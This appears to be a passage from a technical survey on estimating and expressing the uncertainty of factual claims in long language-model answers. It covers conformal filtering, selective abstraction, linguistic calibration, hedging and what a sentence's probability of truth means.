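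Bouchard and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as the filter gets stricter. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of 100 claims, 72 true and 28 false, the filter would keep about 45 true and 5 false, so it would remove 23 false claims but also 27 true ones. That may be worthwhile for a medical leaflet but not for somebody doing early research, who could check the doubtful claims.

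Filtering also hides uncertainty from readers. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer sounds more confident than the original and may lead people to rely on the errors that remain. Their software therefore also reports the original answer, the score of every claim and whether the filter kept it. Readers can still find the claims it removed, but only if they look at the full report.

### Filtering with a guarantee

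A threshold of 0.5 means little if the scores aren't calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a threshold that works with any score. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a guarantee about new cases. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every claim that the filter keeps is true})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

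To set the threshold, a researcher needs $n$ answers whose claims already have truth labels. For each answer, the researcher finds $r_i$, the highest score that any false claim received. A filter that keeps only claims scoring above $r_i$ would remove every error from that answer. If the two false claims about Solvik scored 0.4 and 0.3, for example, then $r_i=0.4$. The researcher sorts these values and uses the one in position

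$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, as the threshold for new answers.

With 99 labelled answers and $\alpha=0.2$, $k$ is 80. If the 80th value is 0.85, the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.85. The value of $r$ for a new answer is unknown until someone checks the answer. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the old ones, this value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than 0.85, in which case the filter removes all the false claims.

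This argument holds even if the scores are poor or aren't probabilities. Poor scores raise the threshold, so the filter removes more claims. An answer with no claims left also satisfies the guarantee, which is why *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, treats usefulness as a separate goal. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output on question-answering and mathematics tasks.

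The guarantee also holds only on average over all prompts, so it can fail for a particular kind of prompt. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested this with 300 answers in each of eight categories. They used a single threshold, with a target of 80% of filtered answers being free of false claims. With Gemma-3 12B, 88% of the filtered answers about movies were free of false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks were.

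Their adaptive method adjusts the filter to the prompt. It first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From this, a small neural network estimates how strict the filter needs to be. This estimate, $\hat\tau(x)$, rescales the uncertainty score $s(a)$ of every claim in the answer to prompt $x$, and the filter keeps a claim when

$$\frac{s(a)}{\hat\tau(x)}\le\hat q .$$

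Here a high score means more uncertainty, and $\hat q$ is a single threshold that the conformal procedure chooses using a separate set of answers. A bad estimate from the network can therefore make the results uneven across topics, but the overall guarantee still holds.

For Gemma, the adaptive method brought artworks up to 81% and movies down to 80%. The average gap between a category's result and the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. An earlier method by Cherian and colleagues also gives guarantees for subgroups of prompts, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes, but someone has to define the groups in advance. In this test, its gap was 2.1 points even though it was given each prompt's category.

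At the 80% target, the adaptive filter removed about 81% of Gemma's correct claims and 82% of Mistral 7B's, about the same as a single threshold did. Mistral's answers had fewer than four claims left on average. An answer fails under this guarantee if it contains even one false claim, and the uncertainty scores weren't good enough to remove the errors without removing most of the true claims too. The guarantee also relies on the fact-checker's labels, which came from GPT-4o and were checked by people on just 40 claims.

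A weaker guarantee could preserve more claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. With a limit of 5%, an acceptable answer could contain one false claim in twenty. This suits a reader who can tolerate an occasional mistake, but not one who needs the whole answer to be right.

### Making claims less specific

Deleting a doubtful claim also deletes whatever is right about it. The claim that Solvik was born in 1871 is false, but it correctly places her birth in the 1870s. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose replacing such claims with vaguer ones, which they call selective abstraction. Their example is the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model that is unsure of the day but confident about the year could keep the year.

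The method has four stages. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims, revises the doubtful ones and reassembles the answer. In the third stage, the model gives each claim a confidence score. For each claim that scores below a threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions and scores those as well. A program then picks the most specific version that scores above the threshold.

| Version | Score |
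|---|---|
| She was born in 1871. | 0.40 |
| She was born in the early 1870s. | 0.70 |
| She was born in the 1870s. | 0.88 |
| She was born in the 19th century. | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the answer would say that she was born in the 1870s, which is true. If no version scored high enough, the method would drop the claim.

An obvious worry is that a model could look reliable by saying almost nothing. Goren and colleagues therefore measured how much information each answer kept. They treated a claim as informative if it applies to few things of the same kind. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_a$ is the set of people to whom claim $a$ applies, its information is

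$$I(a)=1-\frac{\log|E_a|}{\log|E|}.$$

Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The scores depend on which people Wikidata includes, but vaguer claims do score lower.

Goren and colleagues then plotted the share of false claims against the share of information kept at many thresholds, and compared methods by the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Averaging the improvements across five models, selective abstraction had an area 21% smaller than deletion on biographies and 13% smaller on LongFact. Its area was only 7% and 8% smaller, respectively, than that of a simpler method that asks the model to revise each doubtful claim without writing a series of versions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from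 rewording claims instead of deleting them.

### Problems with extracting claims

All of this depends on good claims, which take extra work to produce. Bouchard and colleagues needed one model call to extract the claims and another to rewrite a filtered answer, but these add little to the ten calls that sampling already takes. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that two methods without sampling, P(True) and self-rating, took 30 minutes for 500 answers, while the sampling methods took 1.3 hours. Goren and colleagues found that selective abstraction took about as long as having the model reason for longer and reduced errors more.

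Extraction can also change a text's meaning, which is a more serious problem. If an answer gave Solvik's birth year as 1871 and the extractor changed it to the correct year, 1874, the extracted claim would be true but the answer would still be wrong. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that such changes can make an inaccurate answer look accurate.

Claims can also lose their context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* discusses a claim that John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim doesn't say which regulations, a checker might find that he opposes rules on AI or healthcare and call it false, even though the original sentence was about other regulations. The paper argues that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. By that standard, "She taught in Paris" needs a name but not the title of Solvik's handbook.

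Context matters more when one claim depends on another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that treating claims as independent works for biographies but fails for reasoning. Removing the third step of a proof can leave the fourth without support, even if both are true, and rewriting the filtered answer to fix its grammar can't restore the missing premise. One alternative is to filter claims using a map of their dependencies, but that map may not be available. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes claims can be separated.

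The results also depend on how finely the extractor splits the text. The Solvik biography has six true claims out of eight. If an extractor also listed "She was born in Norway", which follows from her birth in Bergen, seven of nine claims would be true, and accuracy would rise from 75% to 78% without any change to the text. Calibration error and AUROC would also shift because of the additional easy claim. One round of splitting may not be enough to isolate single claims. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) used two rounds because some pieces still contained several claims after the first.

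Splitting text into smaller claims doesn't always help. One method that Bouchard and colleagues tested turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and treats varied answers as a sign of error. The method fails for "Katherine Ryan was an actor". She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers. A question based on the original sentence, which lists all five professions, has only one. On biographies, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 for claims, while comparing claims directly with sampled answers reached 0.72 to 0.79.

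Defenders of claim scoring can argue that a consistent extractor still allows fair comparisons, because every scoring method in a study receives the same claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a small check of 30 samples, in which GPT's splits were 95% consistent over ten runs and 6.4% of the results had errors in splitting or labelling. A conformal filter can also work with an imperfect extractor if the same extractor processes both the labelled answers and the new ones.

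Comparisons are less reliable when claims are extracted in different ways. Liu and Wang used VeriScore to extract claims from the other systems' answers but took CURE's claims directly from its own list. A model that writes its own list could raise its measured accuracy by listing two true claims where VeriScore would have found one. Some of CURE's lead over the original model could therefore come from how it divides its claims.

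## The case for scoring the whole passage or stating confidence in prose

A program that must decide whether to show an answer, withhold it or send the question to a more expensive model needs one judgement of the whole answer rather than 24 claim scores. An answer can also be poor even if every sentence in it is true. If somebody asks what Solvik published and the answer omits her handbook, sentence and claim scores won't reveal the omission, because they apply only to what the text contains.

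Other researchers want confidence to vary within an answer but would express it in words. The model would write "She was probably born in Bergen" instead of attaching a score of 0.7 to the sentence. People use such phrases every day, although they don't all mean the same thing by them.

### Confidence in a whole answer

Huang and colleagues, who proposed giving a probability to each level of correctness, use a definition of "correctness" that can include clarity and completeness as well as factual accuracy. Graders may disagree about these, so correctness is also a distribution. If three of five graders give a biography 4 out of 5 and two give it 3, its correctness is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.6 with probability 0.4.

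They tried two ways of getting a matching distribution from the model. In self-evaluation, the model rates its own answer from 0 to 5 several times, and the share of ratings at each level becomes its confidence in that level. In self-consistency, the model writes more answers to the same question, and the distribution comes from how similar each one is to the original.

A distribution can separate answers that an average can't. Ten ratings of 4 average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and so do eight ratings of 5 and two of 0. The first answer probably has small flaws, while the second is probably excellent but might be worthless. Huang and colleagues accept an answer when

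$$\sum_{s\ge\tau_s}P(s)\ge\tau_c ,$$

where $P(s)$ is the model's confidence in correctness level $s$, $\tau_s$ is the lowest acceptable level and $\tau_c$ is how sure the model must be of reaching it. With $\tau_s=0.8$ and $\tau_c=0.9$, the rule accepts the first answer and rejects the second.

One of their comparisons isolates the benefit of keeping the distribution instead of averaging it into one number. They measured similarity by word overlap on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.27 both ways because the averages were the same. But keeping the distribution lowered ECE-M from 0.36 to 0.29 and raised selective F1 from 0.05 to 0.34. Selective F1 is high when the rule accepts most of the good answers and few of the bad ones. All these figures are averages over five models from 2023 and 2024.

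The better source of confidence depended on the task. On ASQA, self-consistency with a more careful measure of similarity had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.16 for self-evaluation. On news summaries, self-evaluation had a slightly higher correlation (0.19 versus 0.16) and was far better calibrated, with an ECE-M of 0.15 versus 0.65. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, so disagreement between them isn't much evidence of a mistake.

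### A range instead of a point

Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *PIE*, take a different approach, called performance interval estimation. Given a prompt and an answer, their method predicts the score $s$ that the answer would get on a chosen measure of quality, such as FActScore, along with an interval $[\ell,u]$ that should satisfy

$$\Pr(\ell\le s\le u)\ge 0.95 .$$

A prediction of 0.75 is more informative with an interval from 0.70 to 0.80 than with one from 0.40 to 0.95. A cautious publisher could reject anything whose interval extends below 0.70.

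To make a prediction, the method generates three answers to a prompt and measures how well they agree. A statistical model, fitted to earlier answers of known quality, turns that agreement into an estimate of quality and an interval. The error leveled off with about 16 of these earlier answers. Over 11 datasets, the root-mean-square error was 0.14 with the best measure of agreement, compared with at least 0.22 when a language model was shown some scored examples and asked for a prediction.

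The same measure of agreement predicted FActScores less accurately for biographies, with an error of 0.24, roughly the difference between an answer that is three-quarters right and one that is half right. The intervals in the first version of the work were also too narrow. Those based on the best measure contained the true score about 79% of the time instead of 95%, and those based on the model's own stated confidence contained it less than 20% of the time. The revised version, from January 2026, reports well-calibrated intervals.

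### Where one score is enough

Routing is the clearest use for a passage score. Huang and colleagues had Llama-2-13b answer each question and passed the question to GPT-4 when the smaller model's confidence was low. For the same number of GPT-4 calls, using self-consistency to choose which questions to pass on generally produced more good answers than choosing them at random. The version that averaged word overlap into one number did about as well as random choice, so a passage score doesn't always help.

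A system can use the same score to refuse a question when no better model is available. To choose among several answers to one question, it also needs the score to differ between them. Hsu and colleagues list this as a use for their predictions, but in their experiments all three answers to a prompt shared one agreement score. Such a score measures uncertainty about the prompt, not confidence in a particular answer, so it can't show which of the three is best.

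A passage score can't show where an error is. A score of 0.6 for the Solvik biography doesn't show that the errors are in her birth year and the job in Paris, so an editor would have to check all five sentences. A program can average sentence scores into a passage score, but it can't recover the sentence scores from the average.

### Calibrating what the reader believes

Confidence expressed in prose can vary from claim to claim, but it has no obvious number to test. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by Neil Band and colleagues at Stanford University, addresses this by testing the forecasts that readers make from the prose. Someone reads a passage and later uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question, such as "When was Maren Solvik born?" The model is linguistically calibrated if these forecasts are calibrated, so that, for example,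 answers given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time.

This definition also provides a reward for training. If $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer $y$, the reward is

$$R=\log f(x,z)_y .$$

For Solvik, who was born in 1874, the rewards might look like this.

| What the passage says | Reader's probability for 1874 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1874. | 0.99 | −0.01 |
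| She was born in 1874 (60% likely) or 1871 (40%). | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| She was born in 1871. | 0.01 | −4.61 |

Stating a guess as fact earns a higher reward than giving odds if the guess is right, but a much lower one if it is wrong. Suppose a model always has two candidate dates and its first choice is right six times in ten. If it states that choice as fact, its average reward is about −1.85. If it gives the odds as 60 to 40, the average is −0.67. No other odds would do better, because the logarithm, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule.

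Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. They first sampled eight paragraphs on each of 10,000 topics and had Claude 2 merge each set into one paragraph, worded to reflect how often each claim appeared. A claim that appeared in most of the samples might be introduced with "I am fairly sure", and one that appeared in a few with "I estimate a 30% chance". Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly.

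The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward above. Trivia questions from TriviaQA became requests for a paragraph, such as one about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel (*Treasure Island*). Two language models replaced human readers, who would have been too slow and expensive. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph and the other gave each a probability. The reward included a penalty when these probabilities didn't add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph could have scored well by leading the second model to rate every answer as highly likely.

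Human readers then judged paragraphs written for 1,008 new questions.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage of linguistic calibration | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first row is a weak baseline. The accuracy-trained model expressed no doubt, so readers took its claims as certain, and its calibration error equals its error rate. Comparing against it shows that stating confidence is better than sounding sure of everything. The drop from 0.163 to 0.116 is better evidence that the reward itself helps.

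The readers weren't typical either. Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew and to take the text literally. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 interpreted the text as expected, and the best 15 of those went on to the main task. Band and colleagues later dropped five of them because their judgements no longer matched Claude's. The result therefore applies to careful readers who interpret phrases much as the researchers intended.

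With Claude as the reader, the trained Llama had an ECE of 0.108 on trivia. GPT-4 was right far more often but had a higher ECE, at 0.212 when simply told to state its uncertainty as probabilities and 0.119 when given eight example paragraphs. Llama's calibration was worse on unfamiliar material, with an ECE of 0.342 on biomedical questions and 0.266 on individual claims in biographies. On the biography claims, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.210 with the simple instruction.

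Stating confidence in prose doesn't make clear which claim it covers. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence that he had worked for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren". A reader can't tell whether the 75% applies to both teams or to either one.

### Saying "I am not sure"

A model can also express doubt without saying how much. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models in *LoGU* to replace claims they would probably get wrong with sentences such as "I am not sure when she was born." The researchers split existing answers into claims, checked them, rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of uncertainty and reassembled the text. They trained the models on these revised answers, then trained them to prefer the revised answers to the originals, and the originals to versions that expressed doubt about true claims and left the false ones unchanged.

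In biographies by Mistral-7B, the average number of false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5, and the average number of true claims fell from 17.7 to 12.3. About six claims per biography became expressions of doubt. The share of definite claims that were true rose from 39% to 65%, but that measure leaves out both the doubtful claims and the true ones that disappeared.

Some of the doubt was unnecessary. Yang and colleagues counted an expression of uncertainty as justified if the model got the fact wrong when asked about it directly. In biographies, 81% of these expressions were justified, but on LongFact only 55% were. "I am not sure when she was born" also gives less information than "probably 1874", because it leaves out the model's best guess.

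Helpfulness raters preferred a version trained with a 20% target for uncertain claims to both the original and a version with a 60% target. Heavy hedging also made the text less fluent. Yang and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing wording as more natural, but suggest machine-readable confidence tags on each sentence as an alternative. Caiqi Zhang, one of the two lead authors, later developed such tags in LoVeC.

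### From phrases to probabilities and back

The main objection to hedges is that software can't filter by them until someone assigns them numerical values. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection and describes the usual remedies of a fixed list of values, a mapping learned from examples, or another language model that interprets each phrase in context. Band and colleagues needed such a list to score their biographies. Their list came from a 1990 study of human readers and put "possible" at 0.3, "likely" at 0.75 and "almost certain" at 0.95.

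Their definition suggests the reply that a confidence statement is meant to leave its reader with accurate beliefs, so a phrase that readers take to mean 70% works as well as a 0.7. A well-calibrated number doesn't help readers who misunderstand or ignore it. This is a good answer when a person reads the text, but it doesn't help a program that has to filter it.

The reply also assumes that readers agree on what a phrase means. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, allow for disagreement by describing each statement with a distribution of the probabilities that different readers would take from it. They use a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean and concentration are

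$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \kappa=\alpha+\beta ,$$

and a higher concentration means that readers agree more closely. With $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=3$, the average reading is 0.7 but many readers are far from it. With $\alpha=70$ and $\beta=30$, the average is the same and nearly everyone falls between 0.6 and 0.8.

Their method rewrites finished answers, so it needs no access to the model's internals. It estimates a confidence distribution for the answer from the wording or from other signals, such as agreement among 20 samples, and corrects the mean using answers already marked right or wrong. It then searches a dictionary for phrases that readers take to express nearly the same confidence as the corrected estimate, and another language model works them into the text. If "She was born in Bergen" sounds 95% certain but the corrected figure is 70%, the new version might be "She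 was probably born in Bergen".

On three question-answering benchmarks, the method reduced calibration error by 38% to 59% when the correction came from the same benchmark, and by 12% to 62% when it came from another. Agreement among samples was the most reliable signal. The "readers" were three small language models, which Yeh and colleagues checked against human judgements. But the same models supplied the values in the dictionary and judged the rewritten answers, so some of the improvement may not carry over to human readers. The tests also used answers to single questions, not long passages in which readers might pay less attention to each of many hedges.

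### How people read confidence

Research on human readers does not clearly favor numbers or words. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which compares percentages, category labels and natural language, reviews earlier evidence that people can find numerical displays hard to interpret and act on. It also reviews evidence that people differ widely over what "very confident" means, and that small changes in how a model words its doubt can change how much they trust and rely on it.

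Choosing hedges by their average interpretation can't remove these differences between readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its phrases from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions. This makes the average interpretation more predictable, but not each person's. Language is another complication. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collects hedges that models write in seven languages and asks people for a range of probabilities for each. Earlier studies that treated hedges as distributions covered only 15 to 20 English expressions in narrow subject areas.

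For long answers, readers also need to find the doubtful part and decide what to do about it, but marking doubt in more detail doesn't always help. A large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations and for the whole output. Token-level displays made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Unlike token-level displays, those for relations and whole outputs lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

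People who saw the relation-level display also clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. If sentence scores have the same effect, a false sentence with a high score could be more harmful than one with no score. The experiment didn't test sentence-level displays, so it doesn't show whether they would help people find errors or just make them check less.

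## What a sentence's probability of truth refers to

"The probability that the sentence is true" has at least two meanings. It can be the probability that every claim in the sentence is true, or the expected share of its claims that are true, which equals the probability that a claim picked at random from the sentence is true. Two people who know exactly the same things about Maren Solvik could therefore give sentence 2 of her biography different scores.

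### Every claim or the average claim

Suppose a sentence makes three claims, each with a probability of 0.9. Let $X_j$ be 1 if claim $j$ is true and 0 if it is false. The expected share of true claims is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_1+X_2+X_3}{3}\right]=\frac{0.9+0.9+0.9}{3}=0.9,$$

however the claims relate to each other.

The probability that all three are true does depend on how they relate. If they are independent, it is $0.9^3=0.729$. In general, it can't be more than 0.9, because the first claim is true whenever all three are. It also can't be less than 0.7. Each claim has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than $0.1+0.1+0.1=0.3$. Together,

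$$0.7\le\Pr(\text{all three true})\le 0.9.$$

Both extremes are possible. If the claims stand or fall together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the model has the right person in mind, the probability is 0.9. If no two of them are ever false at the same time, it is 0.7. For $k$ claims with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the same reasoning gives

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j p_j-(k-1)\Big)\le\Pr(\text{all true})\le\min_j p_j .$$

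With ten claims at 0.9 each, the range is from 0 to 0.9, while the expected share is still 0.9.

Suppose that in "She was born in Bergen in 1871", the place has a 0.9 probability of being correct and the year has a 0.4 probability. The expected share of these two claims that are true is 0.65, but the probability that the whole sentence is true is between 0.3 and 0.4. A program that deletes sentences scoring below 0.5 would therefore keep this one if it used the expected share and delete it if it used the probability that the whole sentence is true. Someone who wants to quote the sentence needs the latter, while the expected share is the right measure for estimating how much of a long text is accurate.

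### What graded labels teach a model

Zhang and colleagues intend LoVeC's scores as probabilities that a sentence is factually correct, which suggests that the whole sentence has to be true. But they train and test against graded labels, and their stated aim is for each score $c$ to be close to its grade $f$. For the GRPO version, they reward the model using log loss, with the grade in the place where a yes-or-no label would normally go:

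$$\ell(c,f)=-f\log c-(1-f)\log(1-c).$$

The model can't know the grade in advance. If $m$ is the average grade of sentences that look the same to the model, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=-m\log c-(1-m)\log(1-c),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{dc}=\frac{c-m}{c(1-c)}.$$

The slope is negative when $c$ is below $m$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $c=m$. The Brier score, which Zhang and colleagues use for testing, has the same best answer:

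$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-f)^2\big]=(c-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

and the variance doesn't depend on $c$. Both losses therefore favour the expected grade, not the probability that the sentence is entirely correct.

Huang and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in "70% confident" when it describes a whole answer. Even perfect calibration doesn't remove it. If every sentence scored 0.9 gets a grade of 9 out of 10, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but every sentence contains a flaw. The scores would be just as well calibrated if nine in ten of the sentences were entirely correct and the rest were completely false. An expected grade of 0.9 is compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.9 that the sentence is entirely correct.

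The reward code that Zhang and colleagues print raises the reward to the power of 1.5. For a sentence with a 90% chance of a perfect grade and a 10% chance of a zero, this moves the best score from 0.90 to about 0.92. The model can write only multiples of 0.1, so 0.9 is still its best choice. The DPO version has no such formula, but it also learns from grades, because the preferred answer in each training pair has the fact-checker's grades as its scores.

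The grades depend on how serious the errors are as well as how many there are, so they aren't simply shares of true claims either. The fact-checking prompt has GPT-4o give 7 to 9 for "minor issues" and 1 to 3 for "several key inaccuracies". One example in the prompt, that the Great Fire of London happened in 1666 and destroyed nearly half of the city's modern skyscrapers, gets a 2 even though one of its two main claims is true. Another, that Einstein developed relativity as a professor at the University of Zurich and won the 1921 Nobel Prize for it, gets a 6, with only the reason for the prize marked as wrong. By these standards, Solvik's birth sentence might get a 5 because half of it is wrong, or a 7 because the year is off by only three.

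A LoVeC score of 0.8 is best read as a prediction that GPT-4o would grade the sentence about 8 out of 10. To train for the probability that a sentence is entirely correct, researchers could label each sentence 1 if its grade is perfect and 0 otherwise. The average label would then be the probability of a perfect grade, and the same losses would train the model to report that probability. But a sentence with one trivial slip would count the same as one that is completely invented, and the labels would depend heavily on whether the checker can distinguish a 9 from a 10.

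### From claims to sentences in real biographies

The yes-or-no labels that Bouchard and colleagues used show how the two measures differ in practice. Take Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, in which the grader accepted 72.3% of claims and 46.2% of sentences. If every claim were independent and equally likely to be correct, a sentence with $k$ claims would be entirely correct with probability $0.723^k$. Solving for the observed figure gives

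$$k=\frac{\log 0.462}{\log 0.723}\approx 2.4 .$$

The actual number was about twice that. Gemini's biographies averaged 21.8 claims in 4.4 sentences, or 4.9 per sentence. The same calculation gives similar results for the other four models.

| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | Implied independent claims per sentence | Extracted claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 2.4 | 4.9 |
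| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% | 2.4 | 4.0 |

With 4.9 independent claims per sentence, only about 20% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sentences would have been correct. The actual share was higher, likely in part because errors cluster. Suppose half of the sentences cover familiar facts and get 95% of their claims right, while the other half cover obscure facts and get 50% right. Overall claim accuracy would be 72.5%, close to the model's actual claim accuracy, and about 40% of sentences would be entirely correct.

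Extracted claims also overlap. In an example from the extraction prompt, one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields the claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The last claim implies the other two, so all three together are just as likely to be true as the last one alone.

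Subjective claims also explain part of the gap. The accuracy figures for claims exclude them, but the counts in the table appear to include them. For Llama 4, Bouchard and colleagues report 7,972 objective claims in 2,701 biography sentences, or about 3.0 per sentence instead of 4.0, which is much closer to the implied 2.4. But on questions about science and geography, Llama 4's answers still had 4.4 objective claims per sentence, compared with an implied 2.0, so subjective claims can't explain the whole gap.

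Opinions in the sentences, by contrast, probably lowered sentence accuracy and so raised the implied number of claims. The grader may also have applied different standards to sentences and claims. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with the original grader on 82% to 85% of sentences and 89% to 92% of claims.

Multiplying or averaging claim probabilities therefore can't alone give a reliable sentence probability. For these biographies, multiplying gives a figure much too low and averaging gives one much too high. A system that scores claims but needs the probability that a whole sentence is true would have to learn from labelled sentences how errors cluster.

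### Evidence, opinions and dates

Even when a sentence makes only one claim, "true" can mean different things. Because Bouchard and colleagues graded against Wikipedia articles, the event they tested was "the article supports this", not "this is true". If the article contains no errors, the two are related by

$$\Pr(\text{supported})=\Pr(\text{true})\times\Pr(\text{article mentions it}\mid\text{true}).$$

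Suppose a claim about one of Solvik's lesser-known trips has a 95% chance of being true, but an article would mention such a trip only 60% of the time. The chance that the article supports the claim is then 57%. A model that gave the claim 0.95 would look overconfident, although 0.95 is the right probability of truth. The LoVeC prompt is more open to interpretation because it gives GPT-4o the evidence as "relevant information" without specifying how to grade a fact that the evidence doesn't mention.

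Opinions need a separate rule. A fact-checker could leave them out rather than mark them right or wrong, much as a bet is refunded when nobody can settle it. The score would then be the probability that the sentence is true, given that someone can check it.

Missing context can also make it unclear what a score refers to. Two researchers on Bouchard's team checked 410 extracted claims and found that 13 made sense only alongside the original text. A claim's truth can also depend on the date. The Collins example includes the claim that he "is retired", which was true for many years until he died in 2021. A score for such a claim needs a date, especially if the fact-checker uses newer sources than the model learned from.

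A fully specified score would therefore come with a reading, a source and a date. A score of 0.8 could be the probability that a particular checker, using Wikipedia as it stood on 1 December 2026, would find support for every checkable claim in the sentence. This definition is too long to print beside every sentence, but a developer could state it once for a whole system.

### Belief or forecast

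Even once the event is specified, the score could be either the model's credence, meaning the degree to which the model itself believes the sentence, or a forecast, like a weather model's 70% chance of rain. The weather forecast is calibrated if rain follows about 70% of such forecasts, whether or not the weather model believes anything.

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who describe a model's confidence generally mean credence in the literal sense. They think the alternative reading, that researchers only want useful, calibrated numbers, conflicts with many researchers' stated wish for models to be honest about their own uncertainty. These researchers also warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. The warning makes sense only if a model's real confidence could differ from what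 it reports.

Whether models have credences is a separate question, and Keeling and Street consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports aren't good evidence, because it learned to imitate people who talk about their confidence. Abilities such as spatial reasoning might suggest internal degrees of belief, but statistical patterns in language might explain them too. Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model represents a degree of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

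Keeling and Street also argue that, even if credences exist, the usual methods may not measure them. A written score is a random draw from several that the model could have produced. LoVeC avoids this by always choosing the most probable score, but that score may still not match an internal belief. Agreement among samples depends on settings that a user can change, such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the first answer's share to about 0.84, and raising it to 2 would reduce that share to about 0.60, without changing the model. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which words the model can choose, avoids the distortion, but they see no established reason why the resulting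 frequencies should match the model's credences.

Word probabilities raise a different problem because they apply to words, not propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether Solvik was born in Bergen, and the model assigns these probabilities to possible first words of its reply.

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Other words that mean yes | 0.10 |
| "No" and other words that mean no | 0.20 |
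| "Probably" | 0.06 |
| Unrelated words | 0.04 |

The probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.60, but this leaves out other ways of agreeing. Adding them gives 0.70, but the yes and no answers together total only 0.90. Dividing by that total gives 0.78, but this leaves out the 6% chance of "Probably", which also expresses a view about the claim. There is no obvious way to combine it with the rest. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers. Prompts for P(True) usually reduce the earlier problems by allowing only "True" or "False", but their wording can still affect the result.

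One reply is that human beliefs are hard to measure too. The blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts an exchange in which an audience member objects to a speaker's talk of models' "beliefs". The speaker answers that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This weakens any argument against model beliefs that relies on measurement problems alone, but it doesn't show that models have credences. There are also better reasons to attribute beliefs to people, because beliefs help explain their actions.

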